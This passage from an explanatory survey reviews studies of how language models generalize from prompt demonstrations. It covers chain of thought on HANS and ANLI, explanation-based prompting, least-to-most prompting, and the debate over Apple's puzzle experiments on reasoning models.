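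Mueller and colleagues tested ten models: six from OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned version Flan-PaLM, and Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama. Each prompt contained eight demonstrations, or four when eight were too long to fit. Each task had 100 in-distribution and 100 out-of-distribution items. The researchers considered this enough because the sentences come from a small grammar and differ mainly in vocabulary. However, the small grammar also means that the results cover only a few constructions.

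All the models except the oldest GPT-3 model and GPT-3.5 Turbo did well in-distribution, but their out-of-distribution accuracy varied widely. Most errors in question formation came from a third rule, moving the auxiliary that is not negated. This rule gives the right question only when the main verb is affirmative. The demonstrations contradict it, since half of their verbs are negative. Mueller and colleagues suggest that models are biased toward affirmative forms because these are more common in training text, especially at the start of a question. If so, a bias from training overrode the evidence in the prompt, as can also happen with reversed labels.

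### What written reasoning changed

They then added chains of thought to the demonstrations in two formats. The verbal format describes which words form the subject, the main verb phrase and the other parts of the sentence. The code format assigns the same parts to Python variables, such as `main_subject`, and then joins them in the order the answer requires.

In question formation, the verbal reasoning and code formats both tended to raise in-distribution accuracy without improving out-of-distribution accuracy, though for the code format this held mainly for models trained on a lot of code. In the tense task, verbal reasoning lowered both accuracies about equally, while the code format kept in-distribution accuracy steady and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. Someone who chose a format by testing it on items like the demonstrations could therefore pick one that doesn't improve accuracy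 on shifted items, or even lowers it.

Mueller and colleagues prompted models with eight MNLI demonstrations and tested them on 600 HANS pairs, 100 for each combination of shortcut and label. Each arrow goes from accuracy without verbal reasoning to accuracy with it. The last column is the unweighted average of the other two.

| Model | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
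| text-davinci-001 | 56 → 99 | 82 → 2 | 69 → 50.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92 → 97 | 81 → 59 | 86.5 → 78 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 → 97 | 91 → 57 | 81.5 → 77 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 → 100 | 70 → 48 | 83.5 → 74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 → 8 | 39 → 9 | 60.5 → 8.5 |
| GPT-4 | 97 → 97 | 64 → 58 | 80.5 → 77.5 |
| PaLM | 98 → 99 | 60 → 55 | 79 → 77 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 → 100 | 39 → 46 | 69.5 → 73 |
| Llama 2 | 94 → 98 | 68 → 51 | 81 → 74.5 |
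| CodeLlama | 89 → 68 | 69 → 79 | 79 → 73.5 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that chain of thought can make models rely more on syntactic shortcuts. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell for eight of the ten models. GPT-4's 6-point drop is not clear evidence by itself, because the difference between two separate samples of 300 pairs would have a standard error of about 4 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo probably scored 8% and 9% because it failed to answer in the expected form, not because it relied on shortcuts. To score that low with yes-or-no answers, it would have to be wrong almost every time on both labels.

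The averages make the effect look smaller because gains on one type of pair partly cancel losses on the other. Text-davinci-002 lost 34 points on non-entailed pairs but gained 25 on entailed ones, so written reasoning mostly made it more likely to answer "yes". CodeLlama became more likely to answer "no", which raised its accuracy on non-entailed pairs by 10 points and lowered it on entailed pairs by 21. Only Flan-PaLM improved on average.

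The words overlap in every HANS pair, so HANS alone cannot show whether a model answers "yes" because of the overlap or because it answers "yes" more often in general. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs under the same prompts would help separate the two explanations. The results for each shortcut do show that word overlap alone no longer led the better models to wrong answers. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 scored 94% on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, but only 48% on subsequence pairs and 49% on constituent pairs. With written reasoning, its accuracy on constituent pairs fell to 35%.

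### Code in the training data and accurate reasoning

Size did not explain which models handled the shifted sentences best. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama clearly outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at forming questions, and code-davinci-002 outperformed the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Both had trained on much more code, an estimated 20% of their data, compared with about 4% for Llama 2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the nested structure of programs helps models learn the nested structure of sentences. However, CodeLlama had also trained on 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2, and the version they tested was instruction-tuned. Code training also gave no consistent advantage on HANS.

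Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, did worse than text-davinci-002 on the shifted sentences. Mueller and colleagues call this finding preliminary because they could not vary that training step separately.

The code format also let them check the reasoning, by comparing each variable with the correct value and with the final answer. A model could follow a wrong analysis of the sentence or ignore a correct one. Out-of-distribution accuracy correlated at 0.71 both with the accuracy of the reasoning and with how closely the answer followed it. The two reasoning measures correlated at 0.87, so models that analysed sentences well also tended to use the analysis. These correlations do not show that better reasoning caused the better answers.

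In another check, they replaced the meaningful variable names with nonsense words. Code-davinci-002 fell from 97% to 76%, and GPT-4 from 97% to 96%. When the names referred to the wrong parts of the sentence, code-davinci-002 scored 83% and GPT-4 stayed at 97%. GPT-4 evidently learned from the demonstrations what each variable stood for, which is a form of task learning. Code-davinci-002 relied more on the usual meanings of names like `main_subject`.

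Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes and training data of the commercial models are partly guesswork, that the test sentences may have been in the training data, and that better prompts might improve the results. Their tests also cannot show whether a model represents a sentence's structure but fails to use it, or never represents it properly.

### Demonstrations of the same kind as the test item

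An earlier experiment varied how closely the demonstrations resembled the test items. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) introduced a 530-billion-parameter model and tested it on HANS, with demonstrations from a separate set of HANS pairs. The main setup excluded demonstrations from the test item's own template, while the other allowed them, so longer prompts in that setup were more likely to include one.

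Accuracy rose substantially with more demonstrations when templates could match. When they could not, most versions of the model did best with two, and only the largest and longest-trained version benefited from more. The paper concludes that in-context learning does not automatically avoid overfitting to a narrow set of examples.

The first two demonstrations helped largely by showing the answer format, which raised the total probability that the model gave to "True" and "False" from 70% to 100%. Accuracy with two demonstrations also depended on their labels, rising from 70.2% to 73% when both showed entailed pairs. More demonstrations and an adjusted threshold between the two answers raised it to 78.6%. A sizeable part of the error therefore came from a general preference for one answer rather than a failure to distinguish the sentences.

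With 32 demonstrations and a similar adjustment, the model scored 97.5% on swaps of subject and object, where BERT had scored 0%. It scored only 26% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", which can briefly mislead human readers too. It scored 46% on some pairs that people find easy, such as one where a sentence says that a secretary and some lawyers called the president, and the model has to infer that the secretary called the president.

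### Explanations in the demonstrations

Mueller and colleagues' written reasoning consisted of grammatical analysis. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, instead gave each demonstration a short explanation of why its label was correct. The models then had to produce an explanation along with each answer. There were three sources of explanations:

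- people had written them, mostly for an existing version of SNLI;
- GPT-3.5-turbo wrote them from an instruction alone;
- GPT-3.5-turbo wrote them after seeing one human-written example for each label.

Each prompt had eight demonstrations, and the researchers repeated every test with four different draws of demonstrations. They used eight adversarial sets. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes the premises in ANLI as passages of several sentences, taken from Wikipedia in the first two rounds and from more varied sources in the third. The task in PAWS is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and some pairs have nearly the same words in a different order. Its in-distribution counterpart is QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora.

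The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo. "Model-written" refers to explanations that it wrote after seeing human examples.

| Test set | What it targets | No explanations | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Reference set for inference | 71.9 | 78.0 | 75.5 |
| HANS | Overlap between the sentences | 72.4 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| ISCS | Individual words that suggest the wrong label | 64.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 |
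| NaN | Negation of part of a sentence | 70.0 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| ST | Added overlap, negation, padding or misspellings | 62.1 | 65.7 | 73.3 |
| PICD | SNLI pairs that a classifier gets wrong from the hypothesis alone | 64.0 | 72.7 | 76.9 |
| PISP | MNLI pairs whose surface patterns suggest the wrong label | 51.2 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| ANLI | Pairs written to fool a model | 56.1 | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| QQP | Reference set for paraphrase | 81.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
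| PAWS | Paraphrase pairs with reordered words | 42.9 | 53.4 | 54.0 |

The gap between SNLI and PISP fell from 20.7 points to zero because PISP accuracy rose more than SNLI accuracy, which rose by 3.6 points. Across the five models tested, model-written explanations raised accuracy on the adversarial sets by about 6 points on average, but they did not always narrow the gap with SNLI. For Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 74.2% on SNLI and from 57.2% to 63.7% on the adversarial sets, so the gap widened from 9.9 to 10.5 points.

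Human-written explanations lowered average accuracy across the datasets for Zephyr, Vicuna and Llama 2, and raised it for Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo. Explanations that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote without human examples did worse than no explanations for four of the five models. The researchers traced this partly to the explanations' length. When they asked for shorter ones, which averaged 27 tokens, Mistral's average accuracy rose from 46.4% to 56.2%.

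The content of the explanations also mattered. When the researchers attached each explanation to the wrong demonstration, GPT-3.5-turbo scored much lower than it did with no explanations. Random labels had lowered scores only slightly in Min and colleagues' experiments, but a model that has to write an explanation may copy a mismatched pattern into its own reasoning.

In the main table, ANLI is less shifted than its name suggests, because the demonstrations came from ANLI's own training data. A separate test of GPT-3.5-turbo compared ANLI demonstrations with SNLI ones. On ANLI's first round, accuracy without explanations was 62.4% with ANLI demonstrations and 52.6% with SNLI demonstrations. With model-written explanations, it was 68.5% and 65.0%. Explanations thus reduced the gap, which Calderon and colleagues call the target drop, from about 10 points to 3.5. On the second round, they reduced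 it from 7.8 points to 1.2.

### Selecting demonstrations by similarity

A common way to improve a prompt is to search a large labelled collection for the demonstrations most like each test item. He et al. tried three such methods without explanations. BM25 matches words, the cosine method compares vectors of whole sentences, and Set-BSR selects demonstrations that together cover the content of the test item. The "adversarial" columns show averages over all the adversarial inference sets.

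| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5-turbo, SNLI | GPT-3.5-turbo, adversarial | Zephyr, SNLI | Zephyr, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.9 | 61.4 | 67.1 | 57.2 |
| BM25 | 71.4 | 56.0 | 70.1 | 53.7 |
| Cosine | 75.0 | 58.1 | 77.0 | 55.6 |
| Set-BSR | 77.4 | 59.5 | 79.9 | 59.7 |
| Random, with model-written explanations | 75.5 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 63.7 |

Selecting demonstrations raised SNLI accuracy by up to 12.8 points but lowered accuracy on the adversarial sets in five of six cases. Someone who evaluated these methods only on SNLI would choose Set-BSR for both models, although random demonstrations with explanations did better on those sets.

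Choosing demonstrations for their similar wording could make the shortcut look more reliable than it is. Of the 2,419 overlap pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI, 89% support the shortcut. If a search for demonstrations similar to a HANS item returned eight of these pairs at random, about 40% of prompts would contain no counterexample. In the Megatron-Turing test, the matching demonstrations came from the same template as the test item, so they showed the right way to treat that construction. Similar demonstrations seem to help when they share the rule that decides the answer, and they can hurt when only their wording is similar.

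The harm is not universal. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, Set-BSR lowered accuracy on HANS from 88.1% to 85.4% but raised it on PAWS from 65.2% to 72.3%.

### An explanation for every label

Honda and Oka's own method adds explanations for the wrong labels. For each demonstration, GPT-4o writes an argument for each of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. The prompt contains all three arguments and the correct label. The tested model must write its own argument for each label before choosing the best supported one. Each cell below gives accuracy with no explanations, with an explanation for the correct label only, and with explanations for every label.

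| Model | SNLI | HANS | ANLI, round 3 | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 / 90.0 / 90.3 | 88.1 / 86.4 / 88.9 | 61.6 / 65.1 / 67.7 | 83.7 / 82.8 / 78.9 | 65.2 / 63.8 / 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 / 84.7 / 84.0 | 73.1 / 78.3 / 85.4 | 59.5 / 65.8 / 67.4 | 81.1 / 82.9 / 81.6 | 58.1 / 56.3 / 66.4 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 85.5 / 90.0 / 80.5 | 81.0 / 84.1 / 84.5 | 61.3 / 62.4 / 63.4 | 81.1 / 80.6 / 70.8 | 69.5 / 68.2 / 75.9 |
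| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion parameters) | 59.6 / 63.2 / 66.1 | 74.7 / 78.5 / 81.7 | 49.9 / 50.6 / 49.7 | 74.3 / 76.6 / 74.2 | 48.6 / 46.6 / 42.0 |

Explaining every label beat both alternatives on at least six of eight shifted sets for each of five models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it often lowered accuracy on the reference sets. Phi-4's accuracy gap between QQP and PAWS went from 11.7 points to −5.2, but more than half of that change came from lower accuracy on QQP, which would hurt users whose questions resemble QQP.

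A further comparison with GPT-4o on ANLI suggests that the demonstrations' explanations matter less in stronger models. Telling the model to think step by step, with no explanations in the demonstrations, gave 74.9%, 65.6% and 66.0% on the three rounds. Explaining only the correct label in each demonstration gave similar results, as did self-consistency with three samples. Explaining every label, not just the correct one, reached 77.4%, 67.6% and 67.7%. That lead of about 2 points is modest, since the standard deviation between draws of demonstrations was up to 4 points. Asking the model to consider every label without showing it how gave no benefit, because it often produced ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead.

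Honda and Oka also found that explaining every label gave a different answer from explaining only the correct one on 42 items from the first round of ANLI. The answer moved away from "neutral" on 24 of these items and towards it on 14. Many of the successes came from drawing an inference that the passage supports but does not state, such as calculating when an athlete's career ended. Some of the failures came from using outside knowledge about a film director, which the task does not allow.

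### Why written reasoning hurt in one study and helped in another

One possible reason is that Mueller and colleagues emphasize non-entailed pairs, while He and colleagues report overall accuracy. But averaging scores across the two labels would not reverse the result, because nine of the ten models Mueller and colleagues tested still did worse on HANS.

The two studies differ more in their models and prompts. Mueller and colleagues took demonstrations from MNLI and asked whether the hypothesis was "definitely true", whereas He and colleagues took demonstrations from SNLI. Both tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Without written reasoning, it averaged 81% on HANS in Mueller's study and 65.7% in He's. Model-written explanations raised He's figure to 73.3%, still below Mueller's 81%. Part of that gain may therefore come from starting with a weaker prompt.

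The content of the reasoning probably matters most. In Mueller and colleagues' inference prompts, a typical chain notes that the same noun is the agent in both sentences and that the same verb appears in a clause in both, then gives the answer without explaining why those facts make the hypothesis true. A model that imitates this chain will list what the two sentences have in common, and HANS is designed so that such overlap is misleading. An explanation from SNLI connects the facts to the label, for example by pointing out that a child can't do a skateboard trick and eat lunch at the same time.

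He and colleagues' results on HANS support this reading. Human-written explanations lowered HANS accuracy for four of their five models, which agrees with Mueller and colleagues' finding. Model-written ones raised it for all five. Their tests of Vicuna, a model with 30 billion parameters, change only the source of the explanations:

| Who wrote the explanations | Vicuna's accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|
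| No explanations | 69.4 |
| People | 62.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.5 |
| Llama 2 | 67.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.5 |

Explanations lowered Vicuna's score by 14 points or raised it by 5, depending on their source. Human-written explanations led models to repeat the premise and hypothesis instead of giving a reason. In one case, Zephyr wrote that if none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her. This is true, but it does not establish whether the hypothesis, that one of them did support her, follows from the premise.

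An older experiment with a fine-tuned model had similar results. Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained BERT to write an explanation for each HANS-like pair and then use it to classify the pair. The explanations lowered accuracy on familiar and new templates. When the vocabulary was new, 99% of the explanations mentioned people or places that were not in the sentences. Supplying correct explanations at test time raised accuracy drastically. Written reasoning thus helped when it was accurate and relevant, but the models could not reliably produce such reasoning on the shifted items. Neither of the two prompting studies tested the other's reasoning format on its own models, which would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

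### Scores of newer models

Developers of large language models seldom report results on these tests. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that GPT-3 was the only major model whose release paper included an inference benchmark. They tested six base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, the largest with 405 billion parameters. None exceeded 70% accuracy on the third round of ANLI, even with several demonstrations. With no demonstrations, all the models did poorly on both HANS and ANLI. Accuracy rose sharply with one demonstration and levelled off with around ten.

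GPT-4o scored similarly in Honda and Oka's tests, with best results of 88.9% on HANS and 67.7% on round 3 of ANLI. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these figures are not an upper limit for current systems. They show that HANS had lost much of its difficulty by 2025, while ANLI had not. Some of the difference arises because HANS has two labels and ANLI has three, so random answers would score 50% on HANS and 33% on ANLI.

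Leaked test items do not seem to explain the scores. Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models and searched the training data for eight-token sequences from the tests. They found almost none from HANS but many from ANLI, probably because ANLI's premises come from public text. The ANLI overlap did not clearly increase accuracy.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama model got "wrong", and each left some room for interpretation. In an ANLI example from Honda and Oka, GPT-4o inferred that a film was not in English because it had won an Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film, but this did not match the dataset's label. Adversarial datasets may contain more such cases than ordinary ones, because an annotator can defeat a model with a doubtful label as well as with a difficult inference.

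Comparing prompts with and without chain of thought has also become harder. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) found that step-by-step instructions helped models from December 2023 much more than later ones, such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The later models probably reason step by step by default, so a test of current models would have to turn that reasoning off or limit it.

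*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested Claude with and without reasoning on questions about sentences with clauses nested inside one another. A model can sometimes answer these by picking the most plausible event instead of following the grammar. On hard questions at complexity level 6, reasoning raised accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. On easy questions, accuracy rose 48.9 points for implausible sentences and 13.7 for plausible ones, so reasoning made Claude depend less on plausibility. Gemini and DeepSeek models gained more on plausible sentences, so reasoning does not weaken this shortcut in every model.

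Overall accuracy can still hide the fact that a model always gives the same answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no inferences about what is probable. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 54.8% overall, but it scored as high as 99.7% on groups of items where the correct answer was "yes" and as low as 3% on groups where it was "no". Only 9 of the 29 models beat the random baseline of 0.5 on the paper's stricter floor score, including Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.57.

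## Problems longer than the worked examples

Worked examples are usually short because they take up space in the prompt, but users often want the model to solve longer problems of the same kind. For instance, the rule "take the last letter of each word and join them" works for any number of words. A model that has learned this rule from two-word examples should also be able to apply it to four or twelve words, whereas one that has only learned to imitate the form of a two-word solution should fail.

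### Two-step demonstrations, four-step tests

Wei and colleagues ran this test on the letter-joining task from the first section and on a coin task. In the coin task, a coin starts heads up, several people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. The written reasoning consists of counting the flips and checking whether the number is odd or even. The demonstrations had two words or two people, and the test items had up to four.

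| Task, PaLM model and prompt | 2 (as in the demonstrations) | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, 540 billion parameters, answers only | 8% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Letters, 540 billion, chain of thought | 99% | 94.8% | 63.0% |
| Letters, 62 billion, chain of thought | 85% | 59.6% | 13.4% |
| Coin, 62 billion, chain of thought | 96.8% | 91.0% | 72.4% |

Without written reasoning, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 43.9% and 38.3% on the longer coin problems, worse than guessing. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps large models generalize to longer problems. They regarded the two-step tests as toy problems because the model only has to repeat the demonstrated steps with new names. The prompt contains no solution of the right length to copy for problems with three or four names, so success on them looks like evidence that the model has learned the procedure.

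However, accuracy still fell as the problems got longer, and we need to know how it would fall for a model that has learned the procedure.

### What accumulating error predicts

Even someone who knows how to do long division makes slips. If a model follows the right procedure and gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, then on a problem with n steps

accuracy(n) = pⁿ.

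At 98% per step, a model solves 92% of four-step problems but only 67% of twenty-step ones. A decline like this is compatible with having learned the procedure. We can check for it by working backwards from the measured accuracy:

implied accuracy per step = accuracy(n)^(1/n).

If the result stays about the same at every length, a steady rate of errors explains the decline. If it falls as problems get longer, either the individual steps get harder or the model has stopped following the procedure.

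The largest PaLM model's implied accuracy per word is 98.2% on three-word names and 89.1% on four-word names. At the three-word rate, it would have scored 93% on four-word names instead of 63%, so a constant error rate per word does not explain the drop. One possible reason is that the last line of the demonstrated reasoning joins all the letters at once, and this step grows with the number of words.

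### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed a method for this kind of shift. It has two stages, each with its own demonstrations:

1. The model breaks the problem into a series of easier ones. The list "think, machine, learning" becomes "think", then "think, machine", then the whole list.
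2. The model solves these in order, and each prompt includes the earlier answers. Given that "think, machine" yields "ke", it only has to add the "g" from "learning" to get "keg".

The chain-of-thought prompt used for comparison contained the same two lists, one of two words and one of three, but worked out the second without using the answer to the first. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on 500 lists of each length. When the demonstrations gave only answers, the model got every list wrong. The implied per-word accuracies in this table are calculated with the formula above.

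| Words in the list | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 84.2% | 69.2% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 31.8% |
| Implied accuracy per word | 95.8% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.2% | 90.9% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 88.4% | 83.0% | 76.4% | 74.0% |
| Implied accuracy per word | 98.5% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 97.5% |

Least-to-most accuracy declines slowly as problems get longer, close to what accumulating error predicts. With ordinary chain of thought, the implied accuracy per word drops by about four points between four and eight words and then levels off. Using eight independent demonstrations raised chain-of-thought accuracy on twelve words only to 38.4%, which did not close the gap with least-to-most. Most of the remaining least-to-most errors came from dropping or doubling a letter while joining the letters, and very few came from picking the wrong last letter.

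The largest improvement was on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. In its length split, the test sequences are longer than those in the training set. Code-davinci-002 scored 16.2% with chain of thought and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. Text-davinci-002 scored 0% and 76%, respectively, on a sample of 100 commands.

Zhou and colleagues supplied much of the solution method in their prompts. They chose 14 demonstrations to cover the meaning of every kind of SCAN command, and eight more to show how to break down long commands. The result shows that a 2022 model could carry out a plan on problems longer than the demonstrations, but not that it could have found the plan from a few solved commands.

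### Blocksworld and longer lists

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, asked how closely the demonstrations have to match the test problems. They used Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the model rearranges labelled blocks one at a time. A program checks whether the plan works. In the easiest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order the goal specifies.

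The demonstrations used stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems used stacks of up to 20. The table gives accuracy on 261 of these single-stack problems, with prompts ranging from general to specific.

| Reasoning in the prompt | Problems it could apply to | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step", no demonstrations | Any task | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
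| Why each action is allowed and what it changes | Any planning problem in the same formal language | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Put every block on the table, then build | All of Blocksworld | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Build one stack from the table | Single-stack problems | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Accuracy fell steeply with every prompt as the stacks grew. Voting over five sampled plans didn't help, because the five plans were all different for most problems. Stechly and colleagues conclude that models match patterns in the demonstrations rather than learn general procedures from them, and that this works only when the demonstrations closely resemble the problem.

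Their table supports a weaker version of this claim. They write that only the most specific prompt kept most of the improvement, but the prompt with a procedure for all of Blocksworld came within 8 points of it for GPT-4 and beat it by more than 12 points for Claude. These models could use a fairly general procedure but could not keep following it over long stacks.

Stechly and colleagues then extended the tasks of Wei and colleagues and tested GPT-4-Turbo on them. Given the original demonstrations for the coin task, the model scored perfectly on problems with up to four people, and its accuracy first dropped below 90% at 31 people. That corresponds to an accuracy of at least 99.6% per person, so performance on this task does decay slowly. The task is also unusually easy, since the model only has to count the flips.

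Letter joining held up much less well. Averaged over lists of 1 to 20 words, GPT-4-Turbo scored 10.0% with the question alone and 51.1% with the original demonstrations and their reasoning. But it scored 52.5% with only an instruction to think step by step, and 48.2% with demonstrations whose reasoning was wrong. The demonstrations evidently gave the model no new ability, which is good evidence for task recognition. On longer lists, the answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number.

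Two variants are less likely to be familiar from training. One asks for the last vowel of each word, and the second asks for letter 1 of word 1, letter 2 of word 2, and so on. Demonstrations with reasoning raised accuracy from 5.8% to 27.0% on the vowel task and from 1.8% to 26.0% on the second. The model may have learned something from these prompts, but no test used a step-by-step instruction alone for comparison.

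Stechly and colleagues also argue that accumulating error cannot be the explanation, at least in arithmetic. They wrote nested expressions with up to 29 operations, in which every intermediate result is a single digit, so only 118 different operations can occur. GPT-4-Turbo and four other models solved all 118 in isolation, yet GPT-4-Turbo solved only about half of the full expressions. But in a long expression, the model must also find the innermost bracket and copy everything else correctly at each step, and it could make mistakes in doing so even if its arithmetic were perfect. The dropped letters in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were copying errors of this kind.

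### The collapse in Apple's puzzles

These experiments used models that reason at length only when prompted to. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models, using four puzzles whose size they could adjust. Each prompt explained the rules and included a tiny solved example.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Solved example |
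|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 3 disks, 7 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row by sliding and jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 | 1 of each colour, 3 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 | 2 pairs, 5 moves |
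| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given order | Grows roughly in line with n | 3 blocks, 2 moves |

A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole solution wrong. The researchers tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared each of the last two with a non-reasoning counterpart. They took 25 samples at each size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens.

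The non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles but did worse on medium ones. Accuracy fell to about zero for all the models beyond a certain puzzle size, which was around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but wrote shorter ones as they neared that size, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Adding a solution algorithm to the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalize.

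Accumulating errors explain some of this. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so accuracy that declines slowly with each move can drop sharply with each added disk. A model that got 1% of its moves wrong would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and practically none with ten disks. Its first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average, which is roughly where Shojaee and colleagues found the first mistake in ten-disk puzzles, which take 1,023 moves.

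Other results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, better than the predicted 73%. With twelve disks it made its first mistake before move 50, although with ten it got past move 100. At a constant rate, the first mistake in a long puzzle should come at about the same move whatever the size. Claude also failed by about move 4 in River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare on the web, which would mean that familiarity with a puzzle mattered more than its length.

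### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. The clearest mistake was in River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The original study by Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

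Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of room to write their answers. In the first version of the comment, Lawsen assumed that a model has to write out the full list of moves at every step, which would exhaust the token limit at six or seven disks. After readers pointed out that the models do not do this, the corrected calculation, at about 10 tokens per move, put the limit at 12 or 13 disks. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen then argued that models choose to stop early, citing one that cut its list short and gave length as the reason. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end. A model that only stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list.

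Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues respond that the standard program is probably in the training data. Both points seem right. The models could state the procedure, most likely because of their training, but could not carry it out step by step over hundreds of moves.

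The experiment that put the algorithm in the prompt supports this for Tower of Hanoi, where the pseudocode determines every move. The Checker Jumping version is weaker evidence because its pseudocode tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so even a model that followed it faithfully would have to search for the solution.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts per puzzle. To rule out output limits, they asked for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each prompt from the position the model had reached. Success still dropped at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on and often making legal moves back and forth.

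On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, Gemini succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves but follows a simple repeating pattern. It also had little trouble with boats for two, which can get at most three pairs across, so it did not share the three-pair failures that Shojaee and colleagues emphasize. It did worst on shorter puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

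### Hard steps in newer models

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) returned to Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping with newer models, including GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort. They put the best strategy in the prompt and called the model separately for each move, showing it only the current position. This usually beat asking for the whole solution at once. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate on any single move was at most 8%. Voting on each move can remove scattered errors like these.

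On Checker Jumping, by contrast, the models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. The voting in the table continues until one move leads by three votes. LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's own method, has the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its first answers disagree. It combines predictions that start from the current position with predictions that start from the previous one.

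| GPT-5.2, checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves needed | 195 | 224 | 255 | 288 | 323 |
| Solved with one call per move | 0% | 36% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Solved with voting on each move | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Solved with LEAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

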